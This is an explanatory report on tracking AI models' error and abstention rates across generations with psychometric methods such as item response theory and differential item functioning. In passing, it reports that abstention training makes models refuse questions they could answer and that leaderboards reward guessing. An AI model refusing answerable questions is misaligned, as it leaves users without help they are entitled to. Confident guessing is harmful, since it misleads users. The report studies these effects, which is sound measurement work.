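# Comparing the reliability of AI models across generations when training methods change

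## What is compared when reliability is tracked across generations

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta replace their models every few months. With most releases, someone publishes figures on how often the new model answers incorrectly and how often it abstains, meaning it declines to answer. People usually take the trend in these figures across releases to mean that the models have become more or less reliable.

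If a newer model gives fewer wrong answers than its predecessor to the same thousand questions, it may have become more reliable. Or the questions may now measure something else, because the newer model's training data happened to contain them or because its developer trained it harder to reply "I don't know". The count of wrong answers is consistent with either explanation. School testing programmes face the same problem when they compare groups of pupils on one exam, and researchers in psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, have worked on it for decades.

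### Dependable models and precise scores

Engineers and test specialists use the word "reliability" for different things. To an engineer, a reliable system is one that people can depend on. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering to divide this into four parts: whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can recognise that it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. More capable systems do not necessarily do better on any of these. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models for automating medical assessment. Several made no mistakes when they finished the task but failed completely on at least one of three runs.

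*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as reliable if its errors follow a pattern that users can understand and work around. An early model that got nearly all sums wrong was useless for arithmetic, but its failures were predictable, so nobody relied on it for that.

Test specialists use the word "reliability" in a narrower sense. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines the reliability of scores by how well they agree when the occasion, the edition of the test or the person marking it changes. A test can be very reliable in this sense and still mislead, because bias can harm the validity of scores without affecting their reliability, as Lee and Harris (2025) point out in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a 6,000-question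 benchmark of factual knowledge run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. They ran it ten times on a sample of models, and each model's main score had a standard deviation below 0.005. Such steady scores don't show whether the questions work the same way for last year's models as for this year's.

The trends in this report concern reliability in the engineer's sense of dependability. "Precision" is a safer word for the other sense of reliability. Counts of wrong answers and abstentions are popular because they are easy to collect, but they measure only part of dependability, mainly how well a model predicts its own failures.

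### Families, generations and training regimes

A model family is a line of models from one developer that share a name and a broad design, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA, or BLOOM from the BigScience collaboration. A generation is a step in that line, but there is no set rule for how large the step must be or what must change.

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning from human ratings of answers. The data, objectives and post-training steps together make up the training regime.

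Each training stage can change the error and abstention figures. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pre-training pushes models towards false answers even when the training text contains no mistakes. They prove, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Capital cities appear often in the data, and models seldom get them wrong.

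Post-training then changes how a model handles gaps in its knowledge. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes a method that replaces a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result. This improves abstention, though other researchers in the survey found that such training also makes models refuse questions they should answer. However, developers choose between versions of a model partly by leaderboard scores, and Kalai and colleagues found that most leaderboards grade an abstention as a failure, which favours versions that guess. The balance between abstaining and guessing can shift from one release to the next without any change in the model's knowledge.

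Zhou and colleagues separate "scaling up" (more parameters, data and computing power) from "shaping up" (fine-tuning, human feedback and moderation). Their inventory of models shows that successive models in a family can differ in one or both. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both date from 2022 and have 175 billion parameters, but the inventory lists supervised fine-tuning for the first and reinforcement learning from human feedback for the second. Between LLaMA-65b and LLaMA-2-70b-chat, Meta both increased the training text from 1.4 to 2 trillion tokens (word pieces) and added human feedback. Meta also released the LLaMA 2 base model, so researchers can compare it with the chat version while holding pre-training fixed. The inventory has no entries for GPT-4's size, data or computing power. When developers don't disclose these details, outsiders often cannot tell which part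 of the training regime produced a shift between two models.

### Three outcomes and the measures built from them

A conventional benchmark scores each response as right or wrong and counts an abstention as wrong. Three-outcome scoring counts abstentions separately. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, c is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, a is the share on which it abstains and i is the share it answers incorrectly, so c + a + i = 1. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, uses the same three categories under the names correct, not attempted and incorrect. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, which were designed to spend more time reasoning, left questions unattempted more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o.

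Studies draw the borders between the three outcomes differently. Zhou and colleagues count any output that is not an answer as avoidance, including a stray continuation of the prompt. Wen and colleagues exclude replies that ignore or reframe the question, which they class as failures to follow instructions. Early base models often ramble, so their avoidance share, a, is larger under the first definition, and a trend that starts with them will depend on which definition is used. Jackson and colleagues add a fourth class for partly correct answers, such as "25" when the right figure is 24.8. A grader with only three outcomes has to mark that reply right or wrong.

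Researchers combine the three shares in several ways. The table lists the usual measures, with each one calculated for an invented pair of models.

| Measure | Formula | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c | 40% | 70% |
| Abstention rate | a | 30% | 5% |
| Error rate | i | 30% | 25% |
| Hallucination rate | i/(a+i) | 50% | 83% |
| Accuracy when answering | c/(c+i) | 57% | 74% |
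| Prudence | c+a | 70% | 75% |
| Index | c−i | +10 points | +45 points |

The newer model has a lower error rate than the older one, with 25 wrong answers per hundred questions against 30, but a much higher hallucination rate. The hallucination rate counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The older model failed on 60 and gave wrong answers to 30 of them, a rate of 50%. The newer model failed on 30 and gave wrong answers to 25, a rate of about 83%. This denominator shrinks as models gain knowledge, and the questions left in it are probably the harder ones. The two rates therefore come from different sets of questions, even when both models are given the same test. This makes the hallucination rate a poor fit for tracking trends, even if it is useful for comparing models with similar knowledge.

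Prudence carries no information beyond the error rate, since c + a is just 1 − i.

Results for a real pair of models show a different split. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, the older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly, abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. The older model is slightly more accurate, but it does worse on every other measure in the table that has a better and a worse direction. For example, its index is −51 points, compared with −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

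The same name can refer to different formulas, so anyone comparing figures from two publications has to check the formulas first. OpenAI calls the 75% and 26% figures hallucination rates, and Kalai and colleagues also apply "hallucination rate" to all incorrect responses. Under the table's formula, the two models' hallucination rates are 99% and 33%. Jackson and colleagues use that formula with their extra class added to the denominator. "Prudence" also has more than one meaning, since Wen and colleagues report a "prudence score" that is the share of cases calling for abstention in which a model abstains.

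Each measure also implies when a model should answer. Suppose a scheme gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty of L points for an error. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This cut-off is an answering threshold, the confidence above which a model answers instead of abstaining. The index c − i has L = 1, so the best threshold is 50%. With L = 3 it is 75%. Plain accuracy has no penalty, so any guess is worth making. A model scored only on its error rate would do best to abstain on every question.

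A model could still rank well on the index by abstaining. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of those models came close to doing this. The lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

### Constructs and the two-parameter model

All of these measures describe a model's performance on one list of questions, but people almost always use them to infer something broader, such as what the model knows or how readily it answers when it doesn't know. Psychometricians call such an unobserved ability or disposition a construct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to its textbook on AI measurement says that anyone who gives a model a score is making a claim about a construct that nobody can observe directly. It also acknowledges that researchers have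 not settled what the constructs for AI should be. Error and abstention figures involve at least two candidates, how much a model knows and how confident it must be before it answers, and a single score mixes them.

Item response theory (IRT) is the standard way to connect a construct with the answers. It starts from what Stanford AIMS Lab calls the response matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each item (each question or task) and the result in each cell. The two-parameter logistic model then gives the probability that a test-taker answers item j correctly:

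P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a_j(θ − b_j)))

Here θ (theta) is the construct, the test-taker's ability. The difficulty b_j is the ability, on the same scale as θ, at which the chance of a correct answer is one half. The discrimination a_j determines how steeply that chance rises as ability passes b_j. It is unrelated to the abstention share a, despite the similar notation.

If an item has discrimination 2, a test-taker one unit below its difficulty answers correctly 12% of the time and one a unit above it 88% of the time, so the item separates the two well. With discrimination 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, and a single answer is weak evidence of which test-taker is more able. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren, uses this model for short written answers that graders mark right or wrong. NCES's *The Two-Parameter Logistic Model* (2008) multiplies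 the discrimination a_j by 1.7, which only changes its units.

IRT models were built for testing pupils, but Stanford AIMS Lab finds that they also fit AI benchmark data well. It attributes this to the form of the data, which consists of right and wrong answers to items of varying difficulty, rather than to any likeness between AI systems and people. However, a good fit does not establish what θ is.

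The formula allows only two outcomes, so abstentions count as errors by default. With that coding, o4-mini (24% correct, 75% wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% correct, 26% wrong) would probably get similar ability estimates, which would hide the difference in their error rates. An analyst can instead code "gave a wrong answer" or "abstained" as the outcome of interest. Then θ stands for a tendency to err or to abstain, and b_j for how strong that tendency must be before it shows on item j. More complex models keep several outcomes separate.

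### Invariance, impact and differential item functioning

Comparing two generations by their scores presupposes that the items relate to the construct in the same way for both. The psychometrician William Meredith gave this condition, measurement invariance, its general form in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate it for AI evaluation:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), for every value y and every group g

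X stands for the responses, F for their probability distribution, ξ (xi) for the construct and g for the group, which here means the generation or training regime. The condition means that once the test-taker's standing on the construct is known, also knowing the group does not improve a prediction of the responses. In the two-parameter model, ξ is θ, and the condition is that each item has the same a_j and b_j in every group.

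Sühr and colleagues argue that a benchmark can't be assumed to measure the same thing in different language models. Their example is MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on legal material raises its simple average over all questions, and a gain of ten percentage points in law would outweigh a loss of 58 points in chemistry. It would be odd to say that the model's general intelligence had risen. The benchmark therefore measures something slightly different in models with legal training than in other models.

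Sühr and colleagues largely accept that a leaderboard can be useful if it ranks models sensibly, even if it measures nothing broader. Rankings often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test set from scratch, although the accuracy figures change. But Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that rankings hold steady only among models that share the same training data, which successive generations usually do not. Rankings are therefore least dependable for tracking trends across generations.

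An item that breaks the condition shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that test-takers from different groups respond to it differently even though they have the same level of the construct. A real difference between the groups in the construct is called impact. DIF and impact can produce the same raw figures.

Suppose a question asks for the year in which a minor treaty came into force, and has discrimination 1 and difficulty 0. Models of the older generation have an ability of −1 and get it right 27% of the time, while newer models get it right 73% of the time. This raw gain of 46 points could reflect impact, meaning that the newer models know more and have an ability of +1. An older model with that ability would also score 73%, because the item's curve is unchanged. The same gain could instead reflect differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that the newer models still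 have an ability of −1 but the question and its answer appeared in their training data, which lowered the item's difficulty to −2 for them.

An item that shows DIF is not necessarily faulty. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, recommend examining a flagged item's content and purpose. Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* also lists differences in how a test was given among the possible sources of a gap between groups, and language models are sensitive to such differences. For example, Jackson and colleagues tell every model to answer only if it is confident, so a generation with more training in following instructions may abstain more for that reason alone.

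More items help, but the comparison can still go wrong if the analyst chooses the wrong anchor, the item assumed to be unchanged. Wallin and Huang give an example of a five-item test whose items all discriminate equally. Three items work the same way for both groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 units. If an analyst wrongly uses the fifth item as the anchor, the second group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8. The fifth item then appears stable, the fourth appears harder by 0.2, and the three unchanged items appear harder by 0.8 each. If the second group were a new generation of models, this apparent gain in ability would come entirely from the choice of anchor.

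Both descriptions predict the same responses, so testing more models on those five items would never show which is right. Only the difference θ − b_j enters the formula, so adding the same amount to ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Statistical tests for DIF therefore need an assumption from outside the responses, such as that certain items, or most items, have stayed the same.

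## Statistical tests of whether items work the same way

### Four levels of invariance

Measurement invariance can hold in part, and a partial form is sometimes enough. Psychometricians distinguish four levels, which they usually define with a linear model of the score on item i:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the construct, as before. The loading λ_i is how much the expected score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept α_i is the expected score when ξ is zero, and the residual ε_i is the part of the score that the construct does not explain. Each level in the table includes the conditions of the levels above it.

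| Level | What must match across groups | What an analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which construct | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The loadings | How the construct varies and what it goes along with |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | The variances of the residuals | Averages and spreads of the raw scores |

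In *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, Thissen traces the names "configural" and "metric" to Louis Thurstone's work on factor analysis in the 1940s. Other authors call some of the levels "weak" and "strong" but disagree about which, so it is safer to avoid those labels.

Claims that newer models know more, or abstain more readily, require scalar invariance because they compare averages of a construct. Metric invariance supports narrower claims, such as the claim that knowledge rises with model size at the same rate in both generations.

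Even configural invariance can fail. Thissen describes a study in which clinicians rated nine signs of borderline personality disorder in adolescents and adults. Every sign showed DIF when measured against the average of all nine. Adults had relatively high ratings on four signs, including emptiness, and adolescents on the other five, including uncontrolled anger. The pattern suggests two underlying factors, one that increases with age and one that decreases. A benchmark could split in the same way across generations if some questions mainly reflect knowledge and others willingness to answer.

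### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

For items scored only as right or wrong, the two-parameter model replaces the linear one. Its discrimination a_j corresponds to the loading and its difficulty b_j to the intercept. The model has no separate residual variance, so the strict level adds no further constraint.

Uniform DIF is a shift in an item's difficulty while its discrimination stays the same. If an item has discrimination 1 and its difficulty is 0 for older models and −0.5 for newer ones, the newer models' odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are 1.65 times as high at every level of ability. The gap in percentages varies with ability. It is 50% against 62% at ability 0, and 88% against 92% at ability 2.

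Non-uniform DIF is a change in discrimination. If an item's difficulty stays at 0 but its discrimination rises from 1 to 2, newer models do worse than older ones at ability −1 (12% correct against 27%) and better at ability +1 (88% against 73%). Abstention training could have a related effect on a benchmark that counts abstentions as wrong, because weaker models would lose the points they used to get from lucky guesses, while stronger models, which are seldom unsure, would lose few.

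Factor analysts usually test a whole block of parameters at once, such as all the loadings. DIF analysts test each item separately, and if enough items pass, they can compare the groups on those items. This is called partial invariance, and it is the most anyone can realistically expect from a benchmark with thousands of questions.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

The simplest DIF test compares models with the same total score. Mantel and Haenszel devised it for biostatistics in 1959, and Holland and Thayer brought it to educational testing in the 1980s. Here the older models are the reference group and the newer ones are the focal group. The analyst sorts all the models into strata by total score, then counts each group's right and wrong answers to the studied item within each stratum.

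Suppose one stratum contains 100 older and 100 newer models. On the studied item, 60 of the older models answer correctly and 40 don't, while 75 of the newer models answer correctly and 25 don't. The odds of a correct answer are 60/40 = 1.5 for the older models and 75/25 = 3 for the newer ones. The odds ratio is therefore 2.0 in favour of the newer models, even though all 200 have the same total score.

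The next step combines the strata into one weighted odds ratio:

α = Σ(A_k D_k / N_k) / Σ(B_k C_k / N_k)

In stratum k, A_k and B_k are the numbers of older models that are right and wrong, C_k and D_k are the corresponding numbers for newer models, and N_k is the total. An α of 1 means no sign of DIF. For the single stratum above, α = (60 × 25)/(40 × 75) = 0.5. This is the reciprocal of the twofold difference, because the formula puts the odds for the reference group, the older models, in the numerator.

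The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts α to what it calls the delta scale:

Δ = −2.35 ln α

The example gives Δ = +1.6, and the plus sign means that the item favours the focal group. A significance test then compares the number of older models that answered correctly, 60, with the 67.5 expected if generation made no difference. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) sets out a version of this test, which here gives a statistic of 4.4, above the 5% cut-off of 3.84.

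A stratum with models from only one generation adds zero to both sums. This is a problem when newer AI models score far higher than older ones, because few of them then share a total with any older model. The test then compares the weakest new models with the best old ones.

### What the ETS size categories mean

ETS sorts items into categories A (negligible), B (moderate) and C (large) by the size and statistical significance of Δ. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) gives the full rule. An item is in A if the absolute value of Δ is below 1 or Δ does not differ significantly from zero. It is in C if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in B.

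At 1.6, the worked item's Δ is large enough for category C. But with only 200 models, its standard error is about 0.7, so Δ differs significantly from 0 but not from 1, and the item falls into B. Moving it into C would take several hundred models in each generation, with the same percentages.

Cichrová and colleagues translate the two cut-offs into odds ratios of 1.53 and 1.89. If one group has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the other group's chance is about 40% at the lower cut-off and 35% at the higher one.

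These boundaries are conventions. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often misses DIF even in large samples. Cichrová and colleagues object that researchers based many of the cut-offs for other methods on small simulations, or never checked them systematically. For example, one measure of DIF is the increase in R² (roughly, how well a regression fits) when the analyst adds group membership as a predictor. Researchers proposed cut-offs of 0.13 and 0.26 for this measure in 1997, and others replaced them with 0.035 and 0.07 in 2001, so an increase of 0.10 went from negligible to large.

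Items in category A can still affect a trend. Wallin and Huang point out that small effects in the same direction add up across a test, while effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose newer models have a 55% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly on a 100-question test, while older models of the same ability have a 50% chance. Each of these questions has a Δ of about 0.5, well inside category A. Together they raise the newer models' score by two percentage points, a gain of the size that companies announce.

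Even a large effect may not be a reason to drop an item. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for biology educators, describes a question about childhood illnesses on a Czech medical school's admission test. Women did better on it than men, which the reviewers attributed to women spending more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses.

### Logistic regression and multi-group models

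Mantel–Haenszel averages over the strata, so non-uniform DIF can cancel out and go unnoticed. Logistic regression, which Swaminathan and Rogers proposed for this purpose in 1990, can detect both kinds. It models the log odds of a correct answer to one item as

β_0 + β_1 X + β_2 G + β_3 XG

where X is the total score and G is 0 for older models and 1 for newer ones. The analyst fits the equation with and without the terms that contain G and checks whether they improve the fit. If β_3 differs from zero, the gap between generations depends on the score, which is non-uniform DIF. If only β_2 does, the DIF is uniform. In a data set where every stratum had the odds ratio of the worked example, β_2 would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Multiplying by 2.35 gives 1.6 again.

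Both methods use the total score as a stand-in for ability. Wallin and Huang explain that this works properly only if all items discriminate equally. If they don't, two models with the same total can differ in ability. An item that has not changed may then appear to show DIF when one generation is much more able than the other.

Multi-group IRT avoids this by estimating ability and item parameters together. A likelihood-ratio test of one item goes as follows:

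1. Set the older models' mean ability to 0 and their standard deviation to 1, and leave both free for the newer models.
2. Hold the discrimination and difficulty of the anchor items equal across the generations, which puts both on one scale.
3. Fit the model with the studied item's parameters held equal too, and note the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed answers are under the fitted model.
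4. Fit it again with the studied item's two parameters free to differ.
5. Double the gain in log-likelihood. A result above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level.

The analyst then repeats this for every other item. On a benchmark of 1,000 unchanged items, about 50 would be flagged by chance at the 5% cut-off, so *Checking Equity* advises a correction for multiple tests. It also says that a related IRT method, which allows for guessing, needs more than 500 test-takers per group. Schools can supply that many pupils, but no company has released 500 models in a generation.

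Different methods of testing for DIF do not always flag the same items. Thissen applied four of them to data from 1,000 college students on a 76-word spelling test. Among equally able spellers, "shrapnel" was harder for women and "velveteen" was harder for men. The likelihood-ratio test flagged 18 words, 11 of which were flagged by all four methods. One of the other methods flagged nine words that the likelihood-ratio test did not. Reports of how many benchmark items show DIF should therefore name the method used.

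### Finding an anchor

Step 2 of the likelihood-ratio test requires items that have not changed. Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression also need them because they match models on a total score. *Item Response Theory* (2021) notes that Mantel–Haenszel implicitly assumes that the remaining items are free of DIF. Leaving the studied item out of the total doesn't help if any of the remaining items have changed.

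The best anchor is one the analyst can defend before looking at the data. Thissen calls this a designated anchor and says people rarely use one. For language models, a natural candidate would be unpublished questions written after both generations had finished training.

Most analysts search for an anchor in the responses instead. In 1977, Frederic Lord compared Black and White students on 85 items from the SAT, an American college admission test. At first, 46 items differed significantly between the groups. Lord then re-estimated the students' abilities from the 32 items that seemed to work most similarly in both groups, tested all 85 again, and found 38 that differed. This procedure became known as purification. Later versions repeat the cycle of testing and removing items until the list of differing items stops changing.

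A list that has stopped changing can still be wrong, because each round judges the items against those kept in the previous round. Zwick found that purification improves detection when most DIF runs in one direction and can harm it when DIF is balanced, and recommends it when the pattern is unknown. Even when DIF runs in one direction, purification has limits. Halpin's *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (2022) cites simulations in which it produced too many false alarms once about a quarter or more of the items favoured the same group. Benchmark questions that leak into training data would all favour the newer models, so AI trends are likely to fall into this difficult case.

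With Halpin's own method, analysts do not have to choose an anchor in advance. They fit the two-parameter model separately to each generation, setting average ability to zero both times. An unchanged item then looks easier for the more able generation, by exactly the true gap in ability, so each item gives an estimate of that gap. The method takes a weighted average of these estimates, giving less weight to items far from the average and none to the most distant, and repeats this until the result converges. It flags an item for DIF if the item's final weight is zero.

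Suppose six of ten items imply a gap of 1.0 and the other four imply a gap of 1.8. The plain average is 1.32, while the robust estimate is 1.0. Halpin (2024), in *Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, uses the difference, here 0.32, to measure how much DIF distorts the comparison between groups. This measure is more useful for a trend than a list of flagged items because it is in the same units as the claimed improvement.

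Halpin proves that with enough test-takers the robust estimate approaches whichever gap is most common among the items. If the changed items all shifted by the same amount, the estimate is right as long as they make up fewer than half of the test. If each shifted by a different amount, two unchanged items would be enough in principle, because only those two would imply the same gap. But if six of the ten items had leaked and implied a gap of 1.8, the method would estimate 1.8 and flag the four sound items. The proof also requires item estimates much more precise than the differences between items, which is hard to achieve when the test-takers are a few dozen models.

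Other methods rest on similar assumptions. One minimizes the total amount of differential item functioning (DIF). This gives the right answer in Wallin and Huang's five-item test because most of the items had not shifted, but it would fail if most of them had.

### When every item shifts together

Suppose developers train a new generation on so much benchmark-style material that every item becomes easier by 0.5, while the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure stays the same. A new model with ability −0.5 then performs exactly like an old model with ability 0.

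None of the tests would detect this. Mantel–Haenszel would match those two models, because they have the same expected total, and give an odds ratio of 1 on every item. The likelihood-ratio test would raise the new generation's mean ability by 0.5 in step 2, and freeing any item would then not improve the fit. In Halpin's method, all the items would imply the same gap, so there would be no outliers. The analyst would conclude that the benchmark is free of DIF and that the new models are 0.5 units more able.

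The responses do show how items have changed in difficulty relative to one another. If history questions have become easier compared with chemistry questions, the analyst will find the same difference with any anchor, but the responses don't show which subject changed.

Finding no differential item functioning (DIF) is therefore much weaker evidence for a trend than it seems. It rules out uneven changes in the items, such as a leak of a few dozen questions, but the test can't detect a change that affects the whole benchmark equally. Wallin and Huang advise analysts to report how much the estimated gap between groups varies under different plausible assumptions, rather than choose the assumptions that fit best. For a claim about model generations, that range is probably the most informative result of a DIF analysis.

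### Choosing which models to compare

All of these tests need two or more groups. In a study of pupils, the groups usually exist beforehand, but researchers can reasonably divide language models in several ways.

Comparing families, such as GPT and LLaMA, mixes the effects of everything that differs between two developers, including data, model size and post-training. It also provides little information about change over time. Comparing generations within one family removes some of these differences, but a generation may contain only three or four models.

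Grouping by release period lets the test include far more models. However, later models tend to be larger and to have had more post-training, and published benchmarks have had more time to end up in their training data. The mix of developers also changes. Any of these differences could cause an item to show differential item functioning between models from 2023 and 2026.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version isolates the effect of post-training better, because pre-training stays fixed. The comparison still mixes a change in disposition with a change in how well the model follows the requested format, and the two versions usually receive different prompts.

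An analyst can also treat prompts as the groups, which holds training constant because the same model appears in every group. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, does this with a framework called PrismEval, using five open-weight models and 6,005 prompt configurations that differ in features such as the order and formatting of the answer options. The framework separates the general effect of each prompt feature from the remaining effects on particular items. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. A small set of tasks became easier or harder in ways that the general effects did not explain, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks.

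The dissertation also points out that a prompt can change both how hard a task is and how capable the model is. This complication does not arise in ordinary DIF work, where a pupil's gender, for example, stays the same throughout an exam. Giving every generation the same prompt does not remove the problem, because that prompt may suit one generation better than another.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models, told each model to play one of five personas, and varied the wording of the prompt without changing its meaning. For a substantial share of the items, the wording accounted for more of the variation in answers than the persona did. The effect may be weaker for large models answering factual questions.

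Wallin and Huang describe statistical models in which ability and item parameters can depend on several recorded characteristics at once, including continuous ones such as release date, so analysts don't have to rely on a single grouping. This helps only if the characteristics vary separately. If every later AI model is also larger, analysts can't use these methods to separate the effects of release date and size.

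Developers seldom disclose whether a model was trained on the test questions, so evaluators sometimes don't know which models to group together. Statistical mixture models infer hidden groups from the responses, and researchers have used one to look for leaked exam items and the candidates who had seen them. The inferred groups are unlabeled, so outside evidence is needed to show that one of them consists of models that saw the questions.

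DIF results are observational, however the models are grouped. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, notes that nearly all DIF studies compare existing groups, so they cannot establish that group membership caused the difference. DIF between releases shows that an item works differently for the newer models, but only an experiment can show that a particular training step was responsible.

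### Whether test theory for people applies to models

Some researchers doubt that methods from human testing should be applied to language models at all. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a human personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a personality test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. In a language model, the test's items may relate differently to the trait they are meant to measure, or the model may not have that trait.

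The main example is the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. In one reference sample, human averages on these traits range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. The questionnaire words some items in reverse, so a model that gives the same reply to every item scores near the midpoint, and its personality looks human. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) cites work in which a Big Five questionnaire lacked invariance, meaning that its items did not work the same way for people and models. It recommends testing for invariance before using a model's scores in place of a person's.

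This argument is strong against reading human traits into models' scores but weaker against DIF analysis of error and abstention. When an analyst compares two generations of models on factual questions, the item parameters come from the models' own answers, and the analyst doesn't need to assume that a model knows things the way a person does. Sühr and colleagues themselves recommend checks of measurement invariance and object to skipping them.

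They also call for tests designed for AI, and some now exist. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) began with 300 items written for language models and kept 100, which fall under five factors. The models' descriptions of themselves still did not match their behaviour. This is a reason to measure reliability trends by counting errors and abstentions rather than by asking models how careful they are.

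The objection is harder to answer for sampling. Test theory assumes a population of test-takers, and researchers do not agree on what that population is for language models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) treats each model as one individual, while other studies prompt a single model with many personas and treat the results as a sample of people. Counting each model once seems the natural choice for studying trends, but the models are still not independent. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on a handful of pre-trained ones. A standard likelihood-ratio test would treat them all as independent test-takers, so its p-values could be far too small.

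## How a changed measure can look like a changed model

### Splitting a trend into impact and DIF

A published trend is usually the difference between two total scores, so DIF affects it only through the points that the changed items add or remove. Let p_j0(θ) be the chance that an older model of ability θ answers item j correctly, and p_j1(θ) the chance for a newer model of the same ability. If the older model has ability θ_0 and the newer one θ_1, the difference between their expected scores is the sum of two parts:

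Σ p_j1(θ_1) − Σ p_j0(θ_0) = Σ [p_j0(θ_1) − p_j0(θ_0)] + Σ [p_j1(θ_1) − p_j0(θ_1)]

The first sum on the right is impact, the change in expected score that a change in ability would cause if the items had stayed the same. The second is the combined DIF of the items, the gap in expected score between an older and a newer model of equal ability. Wallin and Huang use this second sum to measure the effect of DIF on a total score.

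Suppose a test has 100 items with discrimination 1, and the older model has a 50% chance on each. The newer model has the same ability, but 20 of the items have become easier for its generation by 0.8 logits (units of log odds). Its chance on those items is 69%, so its expected score is 53.8, compared with 50 for the older model. The gain of 3.8 points comes entirely from differential item functioning (DIF). An analyst who assumed that no item had changed would read it as a rise in ability of about 0.15 logits.

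DIF can also hide a real change. If the newer model's ability had fallen by 0.16, the easier items would have made up for the loss and its expected score would still be 50.

The same shift in difficulty adds fewer points on items that are very easy or very hard. If the older model had a 90% chance of getting each of the 20 items right, a shift of 0.8 would add 1.0 point, and at 10% it would add 2.0. A leak of the same size therefore distorts a benchmark most when models get about half the items right.

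When ability and items both change, the change in score can be divided between them in more than one way. Suppose the newer model's ability rises from 0 to 1 while the 20 items shift, and its score rises by 25.6 points. DIF accounts for 2.5 of those points and impact for 23.1 when measured at the newer model's ability, compared with 3.8 and 21.8 at the older model's ability. Wallin and Huang advise analysts to fix one common distribution of ability for such summaries, because the choice of distribution changes which models the result describes.

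Another choice is what counts as a change in ability. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) splits an antidepressant's effect on each questionnaire item into the average effect across all items and the item's deviation from that average. The deviations are equivalent to uniform DIF. If we replace the drug with a training step, the average effect in the 100-item example is 0.16 logits, and the deviations are +0.64 on the 20 shifted items and −0.16 on the other 80. This description predicts exactly the same answers as one in which ability did not improve and 20 items became 0.8 logits easier.

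The better description depends on why the 20 questions became easier. If they are about geography and the newer model learned more geography, the average effect fairly summarizes the improvement on this test. If the questions leaked into the training data, the improvement should count as zero.

Differences in how evaluators ran the test can also add to the gap. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined MMLU results from two leaderboards and found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the two evaluation protocols. A trend that takes older scores from one leaderboard and newer scores from another would include such a shift.

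### Knowing and deciding to answer

So far, each item has had only two outcomes. Abstention adds a second step, in which a model that has some belief about the answer either states it or declines. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists both insufficient knowledge and "an overly liberal assertion threshold" among the possible causes of a wrong answer.

Under the scoring scheme that deducts L points for an error, answering raises the expected score when confidence exceeds L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants a threshold of t therefore sets the penalty at L = t/(1 − t). For example, a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9 points.

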